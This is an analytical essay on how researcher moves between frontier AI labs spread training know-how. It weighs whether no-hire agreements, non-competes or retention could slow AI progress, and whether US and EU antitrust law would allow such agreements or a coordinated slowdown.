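In mid-2025, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and began offering other people packages worth more than $100 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself, to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached.

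The hiring drive involved few people. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an unverified, machine-compiled list, includes 41 publicly reported moves between seven labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta gained 24 of the 41, including 13 in June 2025. The list surely misses many less famous people, but even several times 41 would be a small share of the staff at these labs.

OpenAI, one of Meta's main targets, stayed at the frontier. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and came within three points of it on the Artificial Analysis index, which a Google model had topped a month earlier. Meta was not a contender for first place on either index, more than a year after its spending spree.

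This is weak evidence that the moves made no difference. Meta may have started so far behind that the new staff narrowed the gap without closing it, and OpenAI might have progressed faster if it had kept the people who left. OpenAI was also hiring several people for each one who left, so the loss of one or two dozen people, even exceptional ones, would be hard to detect in its output.

### Start-ups that lose their founders

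Large companies also try to get researchers by buying the start-ups they work for. If a start-up refuses, the buyer can recruit its founders instead. Meta failed to acquire Safe Superintelligence, which is run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross in June 2025. By October, Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch had returned to Meta, reportedly after his start-up had also turned down an offer. Verdict describes both cases as part of a cycle in which well-known researchers leave a large lab, raise money on their reputations and lose colleagues to the large labs within months.

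Thinking Machines is the clearest example of this cycle. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. It raised $2 billion before it had a product. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Lilian Weng, a fourth, announced on July 27 that she was leaving because of exhaustion and poor health. Two days later, she was reported to be leading research on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese account of the competition for staff.

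By the time Zoph and Metz left, Thinking Machines had released only one product, Tinker, which helps customers fine-tune language models. The departures may not explain this small output, because Tinker had already disappointed people in October 2025, when three of the four were still there. They may have left because the company was doing badly. OpenAI has released several models since, but Weng arrived only four months before GPT-6.2, and nobody outside the company can tell what Zoph and Metz contributed.

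### Google's losses in 2026

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), left Google for OpenAI on June 18, 2026. He had co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models. He had left Google before to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought him back. He then stayed less than two years, according to 凤凰网's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced the next day that he was going to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with him, soon followed.

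Google's models did not obviously suffer. In *AI #192*, Zvi judges Gemini 4 Argon good but not quite at the frontier, and reports that its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, topped a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index two weeks later, in October. In *AI #196*, he reports that early users of another model, Neon, gave it remarkably positive reviews in November.

However, a new model takes many months to build. Shazeer left only four months before Carbon, so he may well have shaped it, and any harm from his departure could appear in models Google has yet to release. The AlphaFold group was already breaking up when Jumper left. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors during the previous year, and 13 of the 29 have now left the company. If DeepMind does less protein research from now on, its own change of priorities will be as likely a cause as Anthropic's recruiting.

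Andrej Karpathy's move differs from these because no frontier lab lost him. A founding member of OpenAI, he had worked independently for years before he joined Anthropic's pretraining team on May 19, 2026, so his arrival added to the frontier labs' total labour. Anthropic has since released strong models, including Claude Fable 5.2, but it hired thousands of other people over the same two years, and outsiders cannot isolate the effect of any one hire.

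Some researchers leave the frontier labs to found start-ups. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, had already left to found another start-up. While such people work on something other than frontier models, the frontier labs have fewer researchers between them.

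### What a "recipe" contains

Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" (*peifang*) for the many choices that go into training a model, such as its size, the data mix, the order of the training stages and the tricks that make it work. 华尔街见闻 compares knowledge of these recipes to the manufacturing knowledge that engineers carried in the early semiconductor industry, which patents could not fully capture. Economists call such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person has it from experience and would struggle to write it all down.

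Knowledge of what failed is a valuable part of the recipe. According to 华尔街见闻, the computing power for one complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million. A new hire who can tell a lab that a method failed elsewhere may therefore save it more than several years of her salary. Labs rarely publish their failures, so if researchers didn't move, each lab would have to pay for many of the same mistakes.

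Few people have this experience, because few companies have enough chips to provide it. One headhunter told the Chinese reporters that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large pretraining project. The report gives two examples of such people moving. In 2024, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had been responsible for multimodal pretraining at Alibaba. The report credits him with the rapid progress that led to Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot AI and co-authored the technical report on its K3 model. He worked mainly on training K3 for coding tasks, a strength of Zhipu's.

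In these cases, specialists continued the same work at a new company, as one would expect if researchers take recipes with them. The cases do not show how much the rival would have achieved without those specialists. ByteDance had money and chips as well as Zhou, and the reporters rely on people in the industry who may prefer a story that credits one star researcher.

Technical details can leak before anyone changes jobs. According to the report, they leak most often in job interviews, because some candidates try to impress the interviewer by describing how their current team works. A restraint that stopped companies from hiring each other's staff, but not from interviewing them, would not prevent these leaks.

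Colleagues often move together. Keenable's list shows all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office moving to Meta in June 2025. A group that knows how to work together can use its knowledge sooner than the same people could separately, and its departure does more harm to the previous employer. That employer also loses the group's understanding of how its systems fit together, which *Pathways to AGI* calls "operational understanding".

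Researchers who change labs can take knowledge about safety with them, as well as knowledge about capabilities. *Pathways to AGI* argues that the people who left OpenAI were disproportionately interested in safety, and that what they discover at Anthropic or elsewhere will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. If so, free movement has concentrated safety expertise in some labs at the expense of others.

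When a lab publishes less, competitors have more reason to hire its researchers for what they know. According to Nolan, DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo for some generative AI papers to stop competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says departures rose as these rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to people who wanted to publish.

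### What trade-secret law can stop

A company can sue if a departing employee takes confidential files, but it has much less power over what the employee remembers. The main test so far between frontier labs is a suit xAI brought against OpenAI in September 2025. xAI claimed that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets behind xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI had accused two former employees of taking source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but had not claimed that the recruiter told them to do it. The complaint cited eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but the judge found that it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI",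 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

xAI's second version concentrated on one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that too, on June 15, this time for good. Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI encouraged the taking of confidential information or knowingly received it. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, the judge held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

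Companies can still sue individuals who copy files under the ruling, and xAI brought a separate case against a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. But to hold a rival lab responsible, a company must show what the rival itself did, and it isn't enough that several employees left to join it. Researchers can therefore pass on much of a recipe in ordinary conversation, with little legal risk to their new employer.

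### How the effects add up

A researcher who moves between labs takes their labour and some knowledge to the new lab. Their former colleagues still have most of that knowledge, so the new lab gains more knowledge than the old one loses.

Suppose that labs A and B each have 100 researchers, and that in the formula for research output, labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution is 1. If ten researchers leave A for B, A's output falls by 5.1% and B's rises by 4.9%, so their combined output falls by about 0.1%. If the newcomers' experience also makes all of B's research 0.25% more productive, the two labs together achieve as much as before, and any larger improvement speeds the industry up. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because the example ignores the weeks or months that people need to settle into a new job and the damage to the team they left.

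The direction of a move also affects how soon the frontier advances. Suppose lab A is 12 months from some dangerous capability, lab B is 15 months from it, and each lab's speed is proportional to its output. Lab A would reach the capability about 20 days later if ten researchers moved from A to B, and about 17 days sooner if ten moved from B to A. Moves to the leading lab therefore bring the frontier forward even if no knowledge spreads, and stopping those moves would delay it.

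When researchers leave the leading lab, they shorten the time it could pause without losing its lead, which is a less obvious drawback for anyone who wants a slowdown. In the same example, if ten researchers leave A for B, A's lead shrinks from three months to about seven weeks, and any useful knowledge they bring shrinks it further. If A then paused alone, it would have at most about seven weeks for safety work instead of three months.

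Researchers also move between countries. Wu Yonghui, who runs ByteDance's AI research group, was previously a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and worked closely on Gemini. Tencent has put other researchers from Silicon Valley in charge of teams. If such researchers help Chinese labs catch up, a joint slowdown by American labs would gain less time.

Some companies recruit to weaken a rival. An employee of a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that his employer had identified a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire each one. He said it encouraged those who declined to start their own companies instead, and helped them find investors. ByteDance protects itself against departures by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, and one employee claimed that no one person's departure would have much effect. Yet nearly 70 key technical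 staff left its research group in 2025, and the company raised its bonus spending by 35% at the end of that year, which suggests that it did not consider them easy to replace.

How much knowledge spreads when researchers move is the least certain part of the calculation. Li and colleagues' study of company networks found that when a company became one standard deviation more central to the movement of AI workers, its market value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after adjusting for the number of AI staff it employed. This is consistent with new hires bringing more than their own labour. But market value is a poor measure of research, and a company that is about to do well may simply attract people from better employers.

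## Would no-hire agreements or commitments to stay slow the labs?

If researchers carry knowledge of how to build models from lab to lab, a no-hire agreement between labs should keep more of that knowledge inside the lab that has it. Rivals would have to rediscover what they now learn from new hires. Fewer start-ups would form if founders could not bring a team with them. A lab might also feel less pressure to race, and spend longer on safety tests, if it knew rivals could not copy its latest method within weeks.

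A no-hire agreement would also stop rivals from poaching the leading lab's researchers. The leader would spend no time replacing them, so it may reach a dangerous capability on the same date as it would without the agreement, or sooner. In the earlier example, ten researchers who left the leader for its rival delayed the frontier by about 20 days, and an agreement that kept them in place would prevent that delay.

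### A method that takes 12 months to rediscover

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leading lab discovers a new training method. A follower would need 12 months to find it alone, but only three if it hired someone who already knew it.

| | If the follower can hire | If the labs have a no-hire agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has the method | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Follower has the method | Month 3 | Month 12 |
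| Longest pause the leader could take before the follower has the method | 3 months | 12 months |

The agreement delays the follower by nine months but doesn't change the leader's pace, so the frontier advances as fast as before. Under these assumptions, the leader could stop for safety work for up to a year before the follower had the method, instead of three months. This makes a voluntary pause easier for the leader but does not cause one, since the leader could just as well use the extra time to build its next model.

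The result changes if the follower makes the discovery. Suppose the leader needs the follower's method and would reach a dangerous capability three months after learning it. If the leader can hire the follower's researchers, it learns the method in month 3 and reaches the capability in month 6. Under a no-hire agreement, it rediscovers the method in month 12 and reaches the capability in month 15. The follower, which is slower at everything else, reaches it in month 10. The agreement therefore delays the leader by nine months but the frontier by only four, from month 6 to month 10.

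How much a no-hire agreement would slow the leading labs depends largely on how much they learn from people they hire from other labs. Anthropic presumably learned something from the people it hired from Google DeepMind, but they can only have been a small share of its recent hires. An agreement would prevent few of Anthropic's hires, though perhaps some of the most knowledgeable ones.

### How Apple, Google and others stopped recruiting from each other

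In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other technology companies tried something similar, for reasons unrelated to safety. They secretly agreed not to recruit each other's staff, until a federal investigation broke up the agreements in 2009. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used the sudden end of the agreements to estimate their effect on pay.

Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025) quotes a history by Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng, who trace the practice to 1986, when the film-maker George Lucas sold his computer graphics division to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar. Lucas's company and Pixar agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, to notify each other before making an offer to anyone who applied unprompted, and not to bid against each other. Senior personnel staff enforced the agreement by email. Jobs, who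 also ran Apple, later started many similar agreements, and by Posner and Zheng's count more than 40 companies took part over three decades.

The agreements the government challenged in court in September 2010 were narrower. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*, the companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees. Apple put Google on an internal "Do Not Call List", and Google had a list that included Apple. The bans covered every job, product and place, and had no end date. Still, an Apple engineer could get a job at Google if she applied on her own initiative. For this reason, the Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech* judged the effect to be probably small.

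Chief executives enforced the bans personally. In an exchange that Gibson reproduces, Jobs complained to Google's Eric Schmidt that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple employee. Schmidt replied that the recruiter would be fired within the hour, and Jobs answered with a smiley.

The Justice Department's settlement barred six companies from making such agreements for five years, but the department prosecuted none of their executives. Employees then sued for damages in a class action that covered 64,000 people, according to *Anticompetitive Employment* (2020). As Conversable Economist recounts, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million, after the judge rejected an offer of $324.5 million as too low. Animation and visual effects workers won another $168 million in separate suits.

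Gibson estimated the effect on pay using salary reports from Glassdoor, a website where employees post what they earn. He compared the companies in the agreements with similar companies outside them, before and after the investigation. The agreements lowered salaries by 5.6% on average. An earlier version of the study put the reduction at 4.8% and found that salaries had caught up with those at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft by 2012, according to IZA's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022). Stock bonuses were about 48% lower while the agreements lasted, though far fewer people reported them. Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the total loss at $3.1 billion or more, or around $28,000 for each affected worker over five years. The companies paid $435 million in the main case, about a seventh of that $3.1 billion.

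These estimates are good evidence that the cold-call bans had some effect. Many good engineers are not looking for a job, and learn what they could earn elsewhere only when a recruiter calls. But the estimates measure pay and job satisfaction, not whether the companies innovated more slowly. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and the first phone with Google's Android system went on sale in 2008, both while the two companies had each other on their no-cold-call lists. They might have moved even faster if they had recruited freely, but the hiring restrictions did not stop them from competing to build a new kind of product.

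Nor is it clear that AI labs could copy the arrangement. It relied on friendships and overlapping jobs at the top. NBER's *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* summarises research on the same court records, which found that companies with shared executives or directors were more likely to agree not to recruit from each other. The heads of today's labs include people who have taken each other to court. On the other hand, economists often expect newcomers to undermine a cartel, and this one kept absorbing them for decades. It also paid for itself, because every member saved on wages. An agreement among labs might last for the same reason, whether or not it slowed anyone down. (American antitrust law treats such agreements with great suspicion, which is a separate obstacle.)

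### What happened when states made non-competes stronger

Research on non-competes provides more evidence about innovation. These contracts bind the employee rather than the employer and usually bar her from joining or founding a competitor, so they restrict movement more than a no-hire agreement would. Each US state decides how far its courts will enforce them, so economists can compare states that changed their rules with states that did not.

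Michigan accidentally made non-competes enforceable in March 1985, when its legislature reformed antitrust law and repealed a 1905 statute that had voided them. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found more than 20 pages of legislative analysis that never mentioned non-competes as a reason for the bill. A Michigan lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." The change is useful for research because neither inventors nor employers had arranged it. Marx and colleagues used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes, adjusting for changes in the car industry.

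Inventors in Michigan changed employers less often after the repeal. The drop was sharpest among those with company-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields. Marx and colleagues explain the second result with the example of a speech recognition scientist, whose other job options are mostly at her employer's competitors. A programmer with general skills can move to another industry. A specialist in pretraining large models is in the same position as the scientist, with perhaps half a dozen possible employers in the country.

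California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, and the legal scholar Ronald Gilson suggested in 1999 that this was why Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston. Marx and colleagues describe how Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this idea in 2006. The 2006 study used monthly data from a national survey to compare job changes in the 20 largest metropolitan areas, and found that computer workers in California moved between local employers more often than those elsewhere. But comparing places at one time couldn't show that the law was the reason, because a local culture of job-hopping would produce the same pattern.

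The largest study of the effect on inventions is *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* by Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023). They scored every state's rules for each year from 1991 to 2014 and found 73 changes, nine in ten of which came from court decisions. A judge can change a whole state's rules by settling a dispute between one employer and one employee, and is unlikely to do so because of trends in local research. Johnson and colleagues then compared patenting in 15 states before and after their first change with patenting in 11 states that had no changes. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

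An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16 to 18%. The effect began soon after the change and grew over the next ten years. Johnson and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that companies were simply keeping more inventions secret instead of patenting them. Patents also fell in medicines and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything because competitors can easily copy the product, and listed companies were hardly more likely to report having valuable trade secrets.

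Their results for listed companies are directly relevant to the argument about AI labs. When non-competes became easier to enforce, these companies raised their spending on research and development by 10.4%, presumably because they worried less that staff would take the results elsewhere. Yet they obtained 26.8% fewer patents. Patents that cited another American company's work fell twice as much as those that did not, which suggests that companies had been learning from each other's former employees.

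Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, reached much the same conclusion using a different record of the law changes. They report in ProMarket that corporate patenting fell by about 14% within five years of a typical increase, and the share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31%. Patenting fell by 32% in young technical fields and by 13% in older ones. Johnson and colleagues find that fewer new businesses appeared, but Reinmuth and Rockall find little sign of this and attribute most of the lost innovation to established companies.

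### Would the frontier slow down as well?

If frontier labs responded like the average state, and AI progress fell in proportion to patenting, a year's progress would take a little over 14 months. No lab has yet voluntarily accepted a slowdown that large. There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect.

The studies measure the combined output of a state or an industry, while the pace of the frontier depends on the fastest lab. A region's patents can fall because followers stop catching up, even if the leader doesn't slow down. The results for listed companies are some evidence against this reading, since established firms also invented less when their own staff could not easily leave. But those results are averages over many companies, and a lab that already has most of the best people and methods has less to learn from outsiders than a typical company does.

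Timing is a more serious difficulty. The decline in patenting built up over five to ten years as less knowledge spread, but Amodei's argument for pacing the frontier concerns the next year or two. If the effect of a no-hire agreement grew at the same speed as the decline in patenting, most of it would come after that period. AI research moves faster than most of the fields in these studies, so the effect might appear sooner, but nobody has measured that.

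The setting also differs from frontier AI. Johnson and colleagues left California and Washington out of their main comparison because patenting there had grown so much faster during the 1990s that no other state was a fair comparison. When they put these states back, the effect did not shrink. Frontier labs, unlike a state's average inventor, also need enormous amounts of compute. If an AI lab spent more on research because its staff could not leave, it would probably spend much of the extra money on chips. If compute matters several times as much as labour at the margin, as the labs' spending suggests, those chips could offset a good part of what the lab lost by hearing fewer outside ideas.

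Methods also spread through papers, job interviews and released models, which a no-hire agreement would not stop. Knowledge could spread by other routes in the studies of non-competes too, yet they still found large effects, so the moves of individual inventors must matter a good deal in most industries.

### Restraints that already bind AI staff

Most of the leading American labs are headquartered in California, where they cannot use non-competes. State law voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In 1971, according to Marx and colleagues, the state's courts ruled that an employer could not avoid the ban by choosing another state's law for the contract.

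Britain allows non-competes within limits, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paying them while they waited, which employers call garden leave. Unlike a no-hire agreement, garden leave keeps a researcher from doing capability research for anyone.

The effect is still modest. Suppose every lab had such a rule, a tenth of all researchers left for rivals each year, and each sat out a full year. Roughly a tenth of the workforce would then be idle at any time. With a labour weight of 0.2 to 0.3, research output would fall by 2 or 3%, and a year's progress would take one to two weeks longer. The researchers' knowledge would also become dated while they waited. If American labs are only a few months apart, a year-old recipe may be of little use to the new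 employer.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* discusses a working paper in which Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies pay some researchers to stay idle so that competitors can't hire them, and that society loses the discoveries they would have made. For someone who wants AI to slow down, those lost discoveries are the benefit. But the Center finds the evidence much weaker than the claim. It reads the data as showing only that one group of software companies kept more of their skilled employees after the Supreme Court weakened their patents, which ordinary good management could explain just as well as hoarding.

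Labs can use retention payments, including stock that vests over several years, everywhere, including in California. These payments make it more expensive to hire a researcher away but don't prevent it, because a competitor can cover what she forfeits by leaving early. Meta's 2025 offers were large enough to do this for almost anyone. Smaller labs and start-ups could not have done the same, so retention payments protect a lab best against rivals with less money.

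A researcher might also promise to stay at her lab for the sake of safety, without being paid to do so. Whether this slows the frontier depends on where she works. If she works at the leading lab, her promise helps it keep its pace, which is useful for a slowdown only if the lab intends to use its lead to pause. If she works at a follower, her promise keeps her from joining the leader.

Governments also restrict movement. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Such limits help keep Chinese methods and staff in China, but they do not stop Chinese companies from recruiting in Silicon Valley, as ByteDance did when it hired Wu Yonghui from Google.

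American visa rules work in the other direction, by keeping foreigners out. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The United States depends heavily on such workers, and Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a growing presence of foreign-born researchers in American AI, particularly from China and India. A frontier lab that pays millions for a researcher can easily afford the fee, while a university or a young company may not be able to, so the rule could steer immigrants towards the labs furthest ahead. Tighter limits that even those labs could not avoid by paying would take labour from them. But the researchers would still work somewhere, and those who went to Chinese companies would reduce the American lead that a joint pause relies on.

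### What staff would lose

A no-hire agreement would probably cost researchers a lot of money. If one had reduced stock awards as much as the Silicon Valley agreements apparently did, OpenAI's 2025 awards would have been about $3.1 billion instead of $6 billion. The company could have sold the other $2.9 billion of stock to investors and bought chips with the proceeds. That amount is almost a fifth of what Sevilla and colleagues estimate it spent on research and development that year. People outside the agreement might lose as well. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) finds that enforceable non-competes lower earnings and mobility, and that the harm extends to workers across state borders.

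A no-hire agreement would take some influence away from employees who object to their lab's safety practices. At present a researcher can threaten to join a more careful competitor, which gives her manager a reason to listen. Under the agreement, she could only stay or leave frontier work. Some researchers would stay and keep quiet, while others would leave, as Jacob Coxon did, and the field would lose their labour. It is hard to guess which group would be larger, but people with families, mortgages and unvested stock have good reasons to stay.

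The restraints would also affect new labs founded for safety reasons. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a strict non-compete could have delayed them by a year or more. A no-hire agreement among the existing labs would not have stopped them from founding a company. But it could have cut off their supply of experienced hires if Anthropic had joined, and OpenAI might have demanded that it join in exchange for leaving it alone. People disagree about whether hindering Anthropic would have been good. Without Anthropic, there would be one fewer company at the frontier and perhaps less pressure on the others. But no frontier lab would have offered to admit outside evaluators before its competitors did, and safety researchers unhappy at OpenAI would have had one less place to go.

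## Are agreements between labs to restrain hiring or slow down legal?

Under American antitrust law, a standalone no-hire agreement between labs is usually illegal. An agreement between competitors to develop their products more slowly probably is too, even if they all sincerely fear the product. Labs may still slow down separately, obey a government's orders or cooperate on safety research. Their employees have more freedom to make agreements with each other than the labs do.

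### The two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would forbid most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies them only to unreasonable restraints. Judges use one of two methods to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some conduct is illegal *per se*, or in itself, because it almost always harms competition. The law firm Holland & Knight, in a guide to agreements on the pace of AI development, lists price-fixing, bid-rigging, dividing up a market and limiting output. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the court does not ask whether it caused harm or why they made it. Judges assess most other restraints under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of test often decides the case, because plaintiffs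 usually lose under the rule of reason, where they have to show that the agreement damaged competition in a particular market.

The Justice Department can prosecute a violation as a felony, which carries up to ten years in prison for individuals. Anyone the agreement injured can also sue for three times their loss.

### Where a no-hire agreement falls

Employers compete for workers much as sellers compete for customers. If two labs promise not to recruit from each other, they divide up the workforce, which American prosecutors treat as a form of market allocation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, repeated in their January 2025 guidelines on workers that agreements not to recruit, solicit or hire can be crimes.

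Juries have been harder to persuade. Prosecutors brought their first criminal case over a no-hire agreement in January 2021, against a company that ran surgery centres, and dropped it in 2023. In April 2022 a Denver jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive. The judge had accepted that a no-hire agreement could be illegal in itself, but he told jurors to convict only if the defendants had meant to end meaningful competition for the employees. A jury in Maine acquitted four managers of home-care agencies in March 2023. A month later a judge in Connecticut acquitted six aerospace managers without sending the case to the jury, because their companies had allowed so many exceptions that engineers kept moving between them. A nurse staffing company in Nevada, which had also fixed wages, pleaded guilty and paid $134,000 in fines and restitution. In April 2025 the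 government won a conviction at trial, but it was for fixing nurses' pay, not for a no-hire agreement.

A lab's executives would therefore have a fair chance of avoiding prison. The company would still face civil suits, in which plaintiffs need less proof and can sue on behalf of thousands of employees at once. The Silicon Valley employers paid $435 million in such suits, although prosecutors never charged anyone.

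Courts apply the more lenient rule of reason to a hiring restraint that is *ancillary*, meaning subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. The federal appeals court that covers California decided such a case in 2021, *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare*. AMN, a staffing agency, passed some of its hospital work to Aya, a competitor, on condition that Aya did not solicit AMN's employees. The court ruled against Aya, holding that AMN needed the condition to share work safely with a competitor.

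Labs could use the same exception on a small scale. If two labs each lent 20 researchers to a joint safety project, they could probably agree not to recruit those 40 people until a few months after it ended. A ban on hiring anyone from the other company would go far beyond what the project required. The exception covers hiring restraints that protect a collaboration, and these would do almost nothing to slow capability research.

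European regulators have also begun to punish no-hire agreements. In June 2025 the European Commission fined two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, €329 million in its first decision against a cartel in the labour market. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018, and the shareholders' agreement stopped each company from hiring certain employees of the other. They later widened this into a general understanding not to approach each other's staff. The companies also exchanged confidential information and divided up national markets, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for the hiring restraint. Both admitted their part in exchange for a 10% reduction in their fines.

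The agreement's origin is relevant to AI companies because many of them own stakes in each other. Microsoft, for example, holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*, and it also recruits AI researchers for its own teams. A hiring clause that seems reasonable in an investment contract can become a cartel if the companies extend it to everyone.

### An agreement to develop AI more slowly

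Amodei suggests that labs might coordinate limits on training compute, the kinds of training runs they do and the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight think a court could treat such limits as a restriction on output, and that a safety argument would be unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production. They advise labs to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own development schedule. That is sound legal advice, but it would not solve the problem that made Amodei want coordination.

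Governments have previously acted against competitors that agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay devices that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the Sherman Act, the European treaty explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". The carmakers had a selfish motive, whereas the labs would say theirs is unselfish.

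A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, holding that the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". A defendant may argue that a restraint makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is dangerous. The labs' central claim, that racing each other makes them careless, closely resembles the engineers' argument.

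The second decision, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), involved about 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, whom the city paid to defend poor people. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones gave defendants better lawyers. It still held the boycott illegal in itself, reasoning that only the legislature may decide that a good cause justifies a conspiracy.

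The labs' best argument is that a well-designed agreement would set a safety standard instead of limiting output. For example, the labs could agree that a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before anyone trains it further. Each lab could pass the tests as fast as its engineers can manage, so the labs would compete to make models safe sooner. A common test may also make the product worth more to customers, who cannot check a model's safety themselves. Courts normally judge industry safety standards under the rule of reason because standards can have benefits like these. Courts also tend to reserve automatic illegality for conduct they know well from earlier cases, and no court has yet judged companies that slowed research because they feared the result might kill people.

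It would be natural to object that the standard could serve its authors.

A company that helps to write a safety threshold gains some influence over when a rival's model reaches the market, as AI Central points out. The argument also fits a rule that every lab must pass certain tests, which resembles a quality standard, better than it fits the industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. That wait would apply however safe the model was, so it looks more like a plain limit on output. And the general public would gain most from a slowdown, while courts applying the rule of reason consider mainly competition in a market. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to student athletes, the Supreme Court again refused to give special treatment to restraints with a social purpose.

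Vinson & Elkins, another American law firm, reaches a similar conclusion. It considers joint safety tests and warnings about threats lawful but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A court in San Francisco may soon have to decide some of these legal questions. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's xAI) in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit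 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They ask for a jury trial, triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay for products that competition keeps improving, so if the companies agree to improve them more slowly, subscribers get less for the same money.

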